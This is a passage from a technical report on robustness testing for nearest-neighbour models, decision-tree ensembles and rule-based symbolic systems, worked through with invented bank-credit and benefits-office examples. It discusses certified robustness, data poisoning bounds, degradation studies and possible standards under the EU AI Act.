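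Naik and colleagues tested their program on 3,194 problems with 10 to 100 trees each. Its counts are approximate but have a guaranteed margin of error, and it was about ten times as fast as general counting programs. However, a count of boxes has a serious weakness as a basis for a threshold, because the two sensitive boxes could contain 5% of the bank's applicants or 80%. A standard would have to weight each box by the number of people likely to be in it.

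### Nearest neighbours: the stored data are part of the system

A *nearest-neighbour model* compares a new case with stored examples and copies the answer of the closest one, or takes a vote among the K closest. With K = 1, each stored example has its own region, containing all the points closer to it than to any other example.

Suppose an applicant has an income of 30 and debts of 15, in thousands of euros. The bank has stored one customer who repaid (33 and 11) and one who defaulted (24 and 23). By the Euclidean norm, the applicant is 5 away from the first and 10 from the second, and the two customers are 15 apart. The distance to the line halfway between them is

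**(10² − 5²) / (2 × 15) = 2.5**

A change of €2,500 could therefore alter the answer. With more stored customers, the answer changes only if the altered applicant is closer to a defaulter than to every customer who repaid. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019) find the smallest such change by setting up a separate small optimisation problem for each stored example with a different label. For a handwritten digit there were about 54,000 such problems, but simple distance checks ruled out all but two or three. The exact calculation took under two seconds per image on average.

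A simpler attack, which moves an image straight towards an example of another digit, needed changes 24% larger than the exact minimum, so it made the model look more robust than it was. For larger K, Wang and colleagues have only bounds. With nine neighbours, on a task with two digits, the average smallest change was between 2.18 and 3.79, so the bounds don't show whether it was above or below a limit of 3.

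When each pixel could change by up to 0.1, the one-nearest-neighbour model misread 27% of digits in the worst case, while attacks made a small neural network misread 82%. The neural network was more accurate on unaltered digits, misreading 1% compared with 3%. Wang and colleagues expect nearest neighbours to have poor accuracy on more complex pictures, and do not claim that they are better in general.

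Because the model consults its stored examples every time, a robustness requirement should also cover changes to them. A customer may ask the bank to delete a record, or an employee may enter a default by mistake. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, prove how many added, deleted or altered examples a vote can withstand. Leaving aside the rule for ties, the number is

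**(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2, rounded up, minus 1**

If seven of the nine nearest customers repaid and two defaulted, half the difference is 2.5, which rounds up to 3, and subtracting 1 gives 2. This is the number of labels that can change without reversing the prediction. Relabelling two of the seven as defaulters leaves a vote of five to four, and relabelling a third reverses it. With only one neighbour the number is 0, because relabelling that customer changes the prediction for every applicant whose nearest neighbour is that customer.

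Deletion often does less harm, because the next-nearest customer replaces the deleted one in the vote and may well have the same label. *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN* (2023) shows that after n deletions only the K + n nearest examples can affect the vote. With nine neighbours and two deletions, the tester needs to check only 11 customers.

### Which neural-network tests carry over

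A decision tree's output is flat inside each box and jumps at the edge, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gradient attacks get stuck, as they do on the flat parts of a neural network. Projected gradient descent would find no adversarial example even for the applicant who is one euro from refusal. Nearest-neighbour models have the same flat regions.

| Method in the draft | Linear model | Tree or ensemble | Nearest neighbours |
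|---|---|---|---|
| Performance drop, targeted tests | Work | Work | Work |
| Rare-event simulation | Works | Needs a graded score, which a single tree may lack | Only as fine as the vote count |
| Gradient attacks | Exact in one step | Fail | Fail |
| Separability (estimated slope) | Exact | Fails | Fails |
| Curvature | Always zero, so no use for comparison | Fails | Fails |

Some attacks use only a model's outputs and search for its decision boundary by trial and error. They work on trees but can miss much smaller changes that would also fool the model. On the web spam data, one such attack needed an average change of 0.027 to fool the boosted trees that Chen and colleagues tested. The exact method showed that an average of 0.00076 was enough, less than a thirtieth as much. A standard that covers trees should therefore call for the exact distance to the boundary, or a guaranteed bound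 on it, wherever the provider can feasibly calculate one.

### Perturbations for data in tables

Income, age and missed payments have different units, so researchers often rescale every feature to run from 0 to 1 and then allow each to change by the same amount. If incomes range from €0 to €200,000 and ages from 18 to 78, a change of 0.05 means €10,000 or three years. A yes-or-no feature can't change by 0.05, because its only possible change is 1. Numeric codes for categories cause a similar problem. If 1 stands for a car loan, 2 for a furniture loan and 3 for an education loan, a car loan counts as closer to a furniture loan than to an education loan.

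In *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025) automatically choose the size of the input change for each data set. They look for the size at which an ordinary random forest loses 10% of its correct answers, which was 0.06 for German credit data and 0.00015 for payment fraud data. This is useful for comparing training methods but would be a poor rule for a standard, because it bases the test on one model's weakness and not on the errors that occur in real data. It was also unstable, since in their later training experiment the ordinary forest lost 4% of its correct answers on the credit data and 87% on the fraud data, instead of the intended 10%.

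A better approach is to set a limit for each feature. In *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, Vos and Verwer (2020) let the user fix a feature, allow it to move in only one direction, or set different limits for increases and decreases. For the bank, the perturbation set might look like this:

| Feature | Permitted change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | None | The bank checks it against an identity document |
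| Income | Up to €1,000 either way | Rounding and typing errors |
| Declared debts | Down by up to €5,000 | Applicants may leave out a loan |
| Number of bank accounts | Up only | Applicants can open accounts but not erase old ones from the record |

Vos and Verwer also let the user choose which group attacks. An applicant the bank would approve has no reason to look like a bad risk, so a test for fraud needs to alter only the applications of bad risks. Typing errors can affect anyone, so a test for them needs to alter applications from both groups.

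Some features must change together. Suppose the model also uses the ratio of debts to income, which is 0.50 for debts of €15,000 and an income of €30,000. A test that lowers only the income and leaves the ratio at 0.50 produces an applicant who cannot exist. If the income falls by €1,000 and the debts rise by €1,000, the ratio rises by about 10%, to 0.55. A test that separately limits changes in the ratio to 5% would miss that case.

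Kantchelian and colleagues' exact method can include links between features as constraints, for example that exactly one loan purpose applies. The faster method of Chen and colleagues allows a different range for each feature but treats the features as independent. If the ranges are wide enough to include every real combination, a proof still holds, because it covers all real applicants as well as some impossible ones. A failure may be a false alarm, so the tester should check whether the altered applicant could exist.

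### Training trees to withstand changes

Ordinary decision-tree training chooses the question that best separates the training examples at each step. In *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) instead choose the question that best separates them after an opponent has moved each example by up to a set amount. In their ten-point illustration, a question about one feature classifies eight points correctly, but all ten lie so close to the cutoff that an opponent could make every answer wrong. The robust method chooses a question about the other feature, which classifies seven correctly whatever the opponent does.

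These are their results for boosted trees, with the exact average change needed to fool each model:

| Data | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, robust training | Smallest change, ordinary | Smallest change, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 96.4% | 97.8% | 0.201 | 0.406 |
| Diabetes | 77.3% | 78.6% | 0.047 | 0.114 |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 0.064 | 0.315 |
| RNA sequences (cod-rna) | 96.5% | 88.0% | 0.034 | 0.054 |

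On the digits, robust training increased the distance almost fivefold with practically no loss of accuracy. On the RNA data, it lowered accuracy by 8.5 points and increased the distance much less. The higher accuracy on the diabetes data amounts to two more people classified correctly out of 154.

The type of change used in training also affects how robust trees are. Kantchelian and colleagues added over 11 million altered images of digits during training, each with at most 28 changed pixels. The resulting ensemble was the hardest of their models to fool by changing a few pixels, but it was easier to fool than before when the size of a change was measured in any of the three other ways they tested.

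Gerlach and colleagues compared eight training methods on six data sets. The table gives accuracy on unaltered data, followed by worst-case accuracy for the sizes they had chosen:

| Method | German credit | Payment fraud | Training time, fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random forest | 73%, 70% | 77%, 10% | 0.3 seconds |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 69%, 66% | 76%, 3% | 2.2 seconds |
| Forest trained on noisy copies | 78%, 50% | No result | No result |
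| Forest using Vos and Verwer's method | 70%, 69% | 77%, 76% | 2.5 seconds |
| Robust Boost | 73%, 72% | 78%, 78% | 47 minutes |

On the fraud data, robust training prevented an almost complete collapse in accuracy under attack without reducing ordinary accuracy. On the credit data, random noise was not an adequate substitute for robust training because it gave the worst accuracy under attack, despite giving the best ordinary accuracy.

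The credit results are less impressive than they look because 700 of the 1,000 applicants in that data set are good risks, so a model that approved everyone would score about 70% with or without an attack. Gerlach and colleagues warn that a model can gain robustness by mostly predicting the most common class, and they suspect that some of their boosted trees did this on the fraud data. A threshold for a credit model should therefore limit the errors on good and bad risks separately.

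Verifying a model's robustness can take longer than training the model. The two fastest robust methods, which both produce forests, needed 10 to 100 times as long for verification as for training. Verification time also rose steeply with the depth and number of trees. A provider that expects to need to prove robustness could save time by choosing boosted trees, which were generally easier to verify than forests, or by using fewer, shallower trees.

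## Rule-based and other symbolic systems

A *symbolic system* reasons with explicit rules, facts or constraints instead of learned numerical weights. Benefits calculators, timetable planners and early programs for medical diagnosis often work this way. A person can read every rule in such a system, but a small change in the input can still produce a wrong answer.

Suppose a benefits office pays poorer households a monthly allowance and uses these five rules (all the office's rules and figures are invented):

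1. If the monthly income is below €1,500, the household has a low income.
2. If the household has a low income and a child, pay €200.
3. If the household has a low income and a disabled member, pay €200.
4. If the household has savings of €10,000 or more, refuse.
5. If the monthly income is €1,500 or more, refuse.

### Does the AI Act cover five rules?

The AI Act applies only to systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs. The European Commission's *Recital 12* page lists "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" among the techniques that allow inference. The recital excludes systems "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". People usually write the rules of a symbolic system, so both descriptions can fit the same program.

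The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) classify some symbolic systems as AI and exclude others. Expert systems, which apply rules collected from specialists, count as AI, as do search methods and programs that chain rules together. Database filters and other programs with fixed human-written rules do not. A chess program that uses minimax is also excluded, although minimax is a search method. The Commission counts early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI, but elsewhere mentions "non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining the difference.

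Commentators criticised the version of the guidelines that the Commission released in February 2025. *EU*, by the law firm Linklaters, objects that some expert systems are just deterministic tools that follow rules. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) sees no obvious logic behind the examples, and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) criticises the guidelines as unclear. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) cites a commentator who favours a broad reading that includes complex rule-based systems, because they can be as opaque as other AI. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026) found no earlier work that analyses the technical meaning of "infer" in detail.

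Whether the benefits office's software counts as AI under the Act could depend on how a programmer wrote it. Five "if" statements in ordinary code look like fixed human-written rules. If the programmer instead enters the rules into an inference engine, which chains them by working out by itself that rule 1 leads to rule 2, the program looks like an expert system. Both versions give every household the same answer, so they are equally robust. The classification matters because the Act treats AI as high-risk if it decides who is eligible for essential public benefits. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

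A standard could cover both versions whatever the court decides. Davenport thinks it "was a mistake" to name the ISO/IEC 24029 series after neural networks, at least for Parts 1 and 3, though he accepts that Part 2, on mathematical proof, is about neural networks. The draft of Part 3 that ISO/IEC circulated soon after his remark still covers only neural networks, but it defines stability as the ability of "an AI system" to keep its output the same under specified perturbations, which fits a rule base equally well. Davenport expects the European committee to find a way around the restriction to neural networks, and its planned standard on robustness would be an obvious place to do so.

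### How a symbolic system fails

| Failure | At the benefits office | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Missing rule | No rule covers a poor household without a child, a disabled member or savings | Completeness check |
| Contradiction | Rule 2 pays a household that rule 4 refuses | Consistency check |
| Wrong or missing fact | The savings record is out of date | Degradation study |
| Sharp cut-off | One more euro of income costs the household €200 | Continuity analysis |
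| Case outside the domain of use | An applicant gives an income in Swiss francs | Tests with such cases |
| Solver out of time | The program that schedules home visits does not finish | Tests with less computing time |

Rules apply with the same certainty however unusual the case is. The office's system would handle 1,400 francs the same way as €1,400, so it needs an explicit currency check.

The usual causes of failure in knowledge systems may not be the ones people expect. *Towards a Quantitative Platform Independent Analysis of Knowledge Systems* sorts the failures of three such systems into a common set of categories and contrasts the results with a "long history of assumed reasons" for them. A provider could likewise sort its past errors into categories before deciding which tests to put the most effort into.

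### Checking the rules for gaps and contradictions

Preece's *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems* divides tests into two classes. Verification tests give a yes or no answer, for example on whether the rules are consistent. Evaluation tests need interpretation, for example to decide whether a certain share of test cases the system gets right is acceptable.

The office's rules depend on four yes-or-no facts: low income, a child, a disabled member, and savings of at least €10,000. That makes 2⁴ = 16 kinds of household, and a tester can check them all:

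| Result | Kinds of household |
|---|---|
| Refuse | 9 |
| Pay | 3 |
| Both pay and refuse | 3 |
| No decision | 1 |

The three contradictions arise for poor households that have savings as well as a child, a disabled member or both. In classical logic, a contradiction makes every statement provable. If "pay" is true, then "pay, or the household owes €1 million" is also true, because an "or" statement needs only one true part. But the rules also produce "refuse", which makes "pay" false, so the household must owe €1 million. Many rule engines avoid this by applying rules in a fixed order and stopping at the first decision, so the household's payment depends on whether the programmer put rule 2 before rule 4.

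The office can repair its rules by letting rule 4 override rules 2 and 3, and by sending any household without a decision to a caseworker. A second check would then show that the rules refuse 12 kinds of household, pay three and refer one.

Thirty yes-or-no facts have over a billion combinations, but a logic solver can often search for a contradiction without listing them all. Davenport names such solvers among the basic tools of Part 2, and checking rules with them is usually easier than checking a large neural network. However, these checks compare the rules only with one another. The rules can be complete and consistent but still wrong, for example if the programmer typed an income limit of €1,500 when the law sets it at €1,600.

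### Removing rules and facts step by step

A *degradation study* measures how a system's output changes as its input gets worse. Groot, ten Teije and van Harmelen (2005), in *A quantitative analysis of the robustness of knowledge-based systems through degradation studies*, count both data and knowledge as input, either of which can be incomplete or incorrect. They tested the approach on a large system for classifying vegetation and report that it revealed surprising properties. The method compares a system with itself, so the tester does not need a rival product or access to the system's internal workings.

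For the benefits office, take 1,000 test households and the repaired rules. Of these households, 400 have a low income and a child, 100 have a low income and a disabled member, and 100 have a low income and both. Another 100 have a low income and a child but too much in savings. The other 300 earn too much. The complete system decides all 1,000 correctly, and the tester then removes one rule at a time:

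| Rule removed | Correct | Referred to a caseworker | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (low income) | 400 | 600 | 0 |
| 2 (child) | 600 | 400 | 0 |
| 3 (disability) | 900 | 100 | 0 |
| 4 (savings) | 900 | 0 | 100 |
| 5 (high income) | 700 | 300 | 0 |

The system makes the same number of correct decisions whether rule 3 or rule 4 is removed. But without rule 3 it sends 100 households to a caseworker, while without rule 4 it pays 100 households that are not entitled to payment. Because rule 4 is an exception to other rules, the system gives no sign when it is missing.

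The tester can continue by removing every possible pair of rules, then every group of three, and averaging the results:

| Rules removed | Correct | Referred | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 700 | 280 | 20 |
| 2 | 440 | 540 | 20 |
| 3 | 230 | 760 | 10 |
| 4 | 80 | 920 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |

The curve of correct decisions falls steeply as rules are lost, while wrong decisions stay rare. This is a good way for a benefits system to fail if the office has enough caseworkers to decide the remaining cases. The averages don't show the most important result, which is that all the wrong decisions come from losing rule 4. Five rules give only 32 sets to test, but 40 give about a trillion, so a tester would have to take a sample and should also test every exception separately.

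In daily use, facts are missing more often than rules are. Suppose 10% of the savings records are missing at random and the system reads a blank as "no savings". It would wrongly pay 10 of the 100 households whose savings are too high to qualify. Out-of-date records need a separate test because last year's balance, unlike a blank, looks like a valid entry.

Facts can also change while the software stays the same. *Mutation-based testing of knowledge graphs* describes a test for software that relies on a *knowledge graph*, which stores facts as links between things. The tester alters the graph, runs the unchanged software and judges the results by the original criteria. The tester has to choose alterations that should not affect the result, because a new decision is correct if, for example, a changed fact puts a household above the income limit.

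### Measuring a cut-off

*Continuity and Robustness of Programs* (Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman, 2012) applies ideas from calculus to software. A program is *continuous* if arbitrarily small changes to its input cause only arbitrarily small changes to its output. It is *K-Lipschitz* if changing the input by some amount changes the output by at most K times that amount.

A program with an "if" can still be continuous. For example, a program that computes the absolute value of x returns x for positive numbers and −x for negative ones, and the two formulas agree at zero, where the program switches between them. Chaudhuri and colleagues propose an analysis that checks each branch of an "if" separately, then checks that the branches agree wherever a tiny change could switch the program from one to the other.

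The office's rules fail this check. For a household with a child and no savings, one branch pays €200 and the other pays nothing, and they meet at an income of €1,500. A gradual reduction would pass:

- Up to €1,500, the household receives €200.
- From €1,500 to €2,000, it receives €200 − 0.4 × (income − €1,500).
- Above €2,000, it receives nothing.

At €1,500 the first two formulas both give €200, and at €2,000 the last two both give zero. The payment is 0.4-Lipschitz in income, so a €10 error in the recorded income changes the payment by at most €4.

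A standard should use the Lipschitz version. Chaudhuri and colleagues treat every program as continuous in whole-number inputs, because a whole number cannot change by an arbitrarily small amount without staying the same. If the office stored incomes in whole cents, even the sharp cut-off would count as continuous. The cut-off would still violate a limit on K, since one cent of income can change the payment by €200, which is 20,000 times as much.

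The analysis is sound but incomplete, so some continuous programs do not pass. It also assumes exact arithmetic. Chaudhuri and colleagues acknowledge that whole software systems are rarely continuous, so the method is more useful for individual modules.

A standard also cannot forbid cut-offs that the law requires. The gradual reduction would give money to households with incomes between €1,500 and €2,000 that currently receive none, and only lawmakers can make that change. The software provider can find the households close to a cut-off and have someone check their income, much as a bank could check cases where a decision tree's output flips.

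### Plans that stop working

A planner can be stable in one output and unstable in another. Chaudhuri and colleagues include the example of a program that finds the shortest route through a network. If every road's travel time changes by at most one minute, the shortest total time changes by at most one minute per road in the network, but the route itself may change completely. A test that required the same route would fail a planner for switching between two routes with almost equal travel times, so the tester should compare travel times instead.

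In another of their examples, choosing the most valuable items that fit a budget, a small change in the input can greatly change even the total value. Suppose a benefits officer has 480 minutes for home visits, and two equally valuable visits of 240 minutes fill the day exactly. If the estimate for one visit rises to 241 minutes, only one visit fits and the total value halves.

Testing a plan measures something different from testing the planner. To test a plan, the tester keeps it fixed and changes the conditions. For example, a plan with three 150-minute visits and 30 minutes to spare still works if every visit overruns by up to 10 minutes. The tester can prove this with simple arithmetic. For more complicated plans, the tester can simulate many days and count the failures. To test the planner, the tester changes the conditions and lets it make a new plan. This test suits an office that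 can reschedule during the day, but not one that can't change the plan because its officers have already left.

The planner may also run out of time. Some reasoning programs, called *anytime* algorithms, can stop early and return the best answer so far. *Initial Framework for Measuring and Evaluating Heuristic Problem Solving* (Huang, ten Teije and colleagues, 2009) includes performance profiles, which show how the quality of the answer rises with computing time, among the tools for evaluating these algorithms. Suppose the planner places 90% of the visits after five seconds and 97% after ten. If the office allows ten seconds but its server runs at half speed on busy mornings, the planner will place only 90% then. A robustness test should therefore include a slow server and an unusually long list of visits.

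### Proof, slope or coverage

Each of these assessments supports a different kind of threshold.

The office could require a proof that no combination of facts leads to both "pay" and "refuse". The proof either passes or fails, and it covers every possible household, so the office needs no sample or confidence level. For small rule bases, there is little reason to accept weaker evidence.

A limit on degradation is more informative where some loss is inevitable. In *Characterising Problem Solving Methods by gradual requirements*, ten Teije and van Harmelen argue for replacing yes-or-no requirements with gradual ones. The office could require that when 10% of the records are missing, the system decides at most 0.5% of cases wrongly and refers at most 10%. Limiting only how steeply performance falls could do harm, because if all income records disappear, a good system should no longer make payments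 on its own, and its share of correct decisions will fall sharply.

Coverage is the share of cases for which the rules produce a decision. It has to count households rather than combinations of facts, because the gap in the office's original rules affects only one of 16 kinds of household, but that kind, single adults without savings, could make up a third of applicants. Coverage is also easy to inflate, because a final rule that refuses everyone else brings it to 100%.

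### Defaults, conflicting records and "unknown"

A *default rule* applies when no other rule does. The office's default is to refer the household to a caseworker. If the default were to refuse, the loss of one rule would have these average effects on the 1,000 test households:

| Default | Correct | Referred | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refer to a caseworker | 700 | 280 | 20 |
| Refuse | 760 | 0 | 240 |

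Refusing gives more correct decisions, because the households that earn too much should be refused anyway, but it also gives 12 times as many wrong ones. A threshold on the share of correct decisions would favour the version that wrongly refuses hundreds of poor households, so a standard should limit wrong decisions separately.

*Inconsistency-tolerant reasoning* lets a system keep working when its facts conflict. One approach is to list every way of restoring consistency by discarding as little as possible, and to accept only the conclusions that hold in all of them. Suppose the tax register puts a family's income at €1,400 and the employer reports €1,600. If the family has a child and no savings, it qualifies for the allowance at €1,400 but not at €1,600, so the system refers the case. If the family has €12,000 in savings, it doesn't qualify at either figure, so the system can refuse the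 allowance. The computation required grows quickly, because twenty independent conflicts between pairs of records give over a million versions to compare, although a good program can ignore conflicts that do not affect the case.

The system can also treat missing facts as "unknown" instead of "no". With 10% of the savings records missing, it would refer 70 of the 700 poor households to a caseworker and avoid the 10 wrong payments. The 300 households that earn too much would be unaffected, because they are ineligible whatever their savings. Whether avoiding 10 wrong payments justifies 60 unnecessary referrals depends on how long a family waits for a caseworker.

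### When a neural network supplies the facts

Many systems combine learned and symbolic parts. In one design, developers build knowledge into a learned model. People usually judge such models by predictive performance, so *An Empirical Study on the Robustness of Knowledge Injection Techniques*, by Rafanelli, Magnini and colleagues, tested how well they cope with degraded data. In another design, a neural network reads the input and passes facts to a set of rules.

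Suppose a network reads scanned application forms. For one family, it gives a probability of 0.9 that there is a child and 0.8 that the income is low. Rule 2 needs both. If the two readings are independent, the probability that the family qualifies is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A coffee stain then lowers each probability by 0.1:

| Rule requires | Clean form | Stained form | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both facts | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 0.16 |
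| Either fact | 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.98 | 1 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.94 | 0.04 |

A rule that joins facts with "and" can therefore enlarge a reading error, and one that joins them with "or" can shrink it. Testing the network alone would not reveal this. The independence assumption also matters, since one stain can spoil both readings. Without that assumption, the probability that both facts hold on the clean form could be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.8.

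*A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) extends the proof methods for neural networks to systems that combine a network with symbolic rules. The method converts the rules into a circuit of additions, subtractions and multiplications and attaches it to the network's output. An ordinary verification program can then calculate bounds for the whole system.

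The first test used a system that reads several handwritten digits and adds them up. The system had to give the correct sum even when each pixel changed by up to 0.001. The program proved this for 90.6% of the test cases with two digits and 76.67% with five. The decline comes almost entirely from the network. If 90.6% of pairs are safe, about 95.2% of single digits are, and the chance that five digits are all safe is 0.952⁵, or about 78%. An exact calculation through the rules gave 78.31%, so the faster method lost less than two percentage points. In the worst case, the exact calculation has to try every combination of upper and lower limits, which means 2ⁿ combinations for n facts. With six digits, it finished fewer than 5% of the cases in 72 hours.

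The other test used dashcam pictures. One network detects red lights and cars ahead, and a second chooses between braking and accelerating. The rule is that the car must brake if there is a red light or a car in front. The probability that the system obeys the rule is

**p(brake) + p(accelerate) × (1 − p(red light)) × (1 − p(car in front))**

With the values 0.7, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, this gives 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.724. A picture counts as robust if the result stays above 0.5 for every permitted change.

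| Largest change per pixel | Pictures proved robust |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.82% |
| 0.0001 | 82.64% |
| 0.0005 | 6.21% |
| 0.001 | 0% |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness level, far less than a raindrop on the lens would cause. The method is incomplete, so 0% means that it proved nothing at that size, not that every picture can fool the system. Manginas and colleagues expect certified training to let it handle larger changes.

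A system can satisfy the rule and still drive through a red light. Suppose the light is red, but the first network, the detector, gives a probability of only 0.01 to a red light and 0.01 to a car in front, and the second network accelerates with a probability of 0.99. The formula gives 0.98, so the system passes easily. Better proofs would not fix this, because the rule checks only whether the two networks are consistent with each other, not whether the detector is correct. A standard should therefore require a separate limit on how often the detector misses red lights, tested on pictures with known answers.

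### The right answer to the wrong question

A language model can also translate a person's question into formal logic for a solver to answer. Davenport suggests accepting that generative AI may be unreliable and building a symbolic system around it. He illustrates this unreliability with a puzzle that the mathematician Timothy Gowers gave ChatGPT in 2024. A farmer has to cross a river with two chickens, in a boat that holds one person and two animals. The farmer needs only one crossing, but ChatGPT answered five.

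A solver with the correct description would find the one-crossing solution. But in the famous version of the puzzle, with a wolf, a goat and a cabbage, the boat has room for only one of them besides the farmer. If the language model included that limit in its description, the solver would return a three-crossing solution and could validly prove that no shorter one exists under that limit, which the actual puzzle does not have.

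The same can happen at the benefits office. An applicant writes, "I have two children, but they live with their father," and the model records a household with two children. The solver then applies the rules correctly to incorrect facts. If the model mistranslates 3% of applications, up to 3% of the decisions can be wrong even if the solver makes no mistakes. A robustness threshold has to cover the whole process, from the applicant's words to the decision.

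As a partial check, the tester can reword the same application several ways, have the model translate each version, and use the solver to look for any case in which the translations would lead to different decisions. This finds unstable translations but not an error that all the translations share. Finding a shared error requires applications that people have translated correctly by hand.

Davenport writes that he has "no idea how/if" this combination of language models and symbolic reasoning can be made standard. The office could at least have the system restate its recorded facts in plain language and ask the applicant to confirm them. Most applicants would notice if the system had wrongly recorded two children as living with them. Someone who knows the law has to check the rules, because few applicants would notice a mistranslated regulation.
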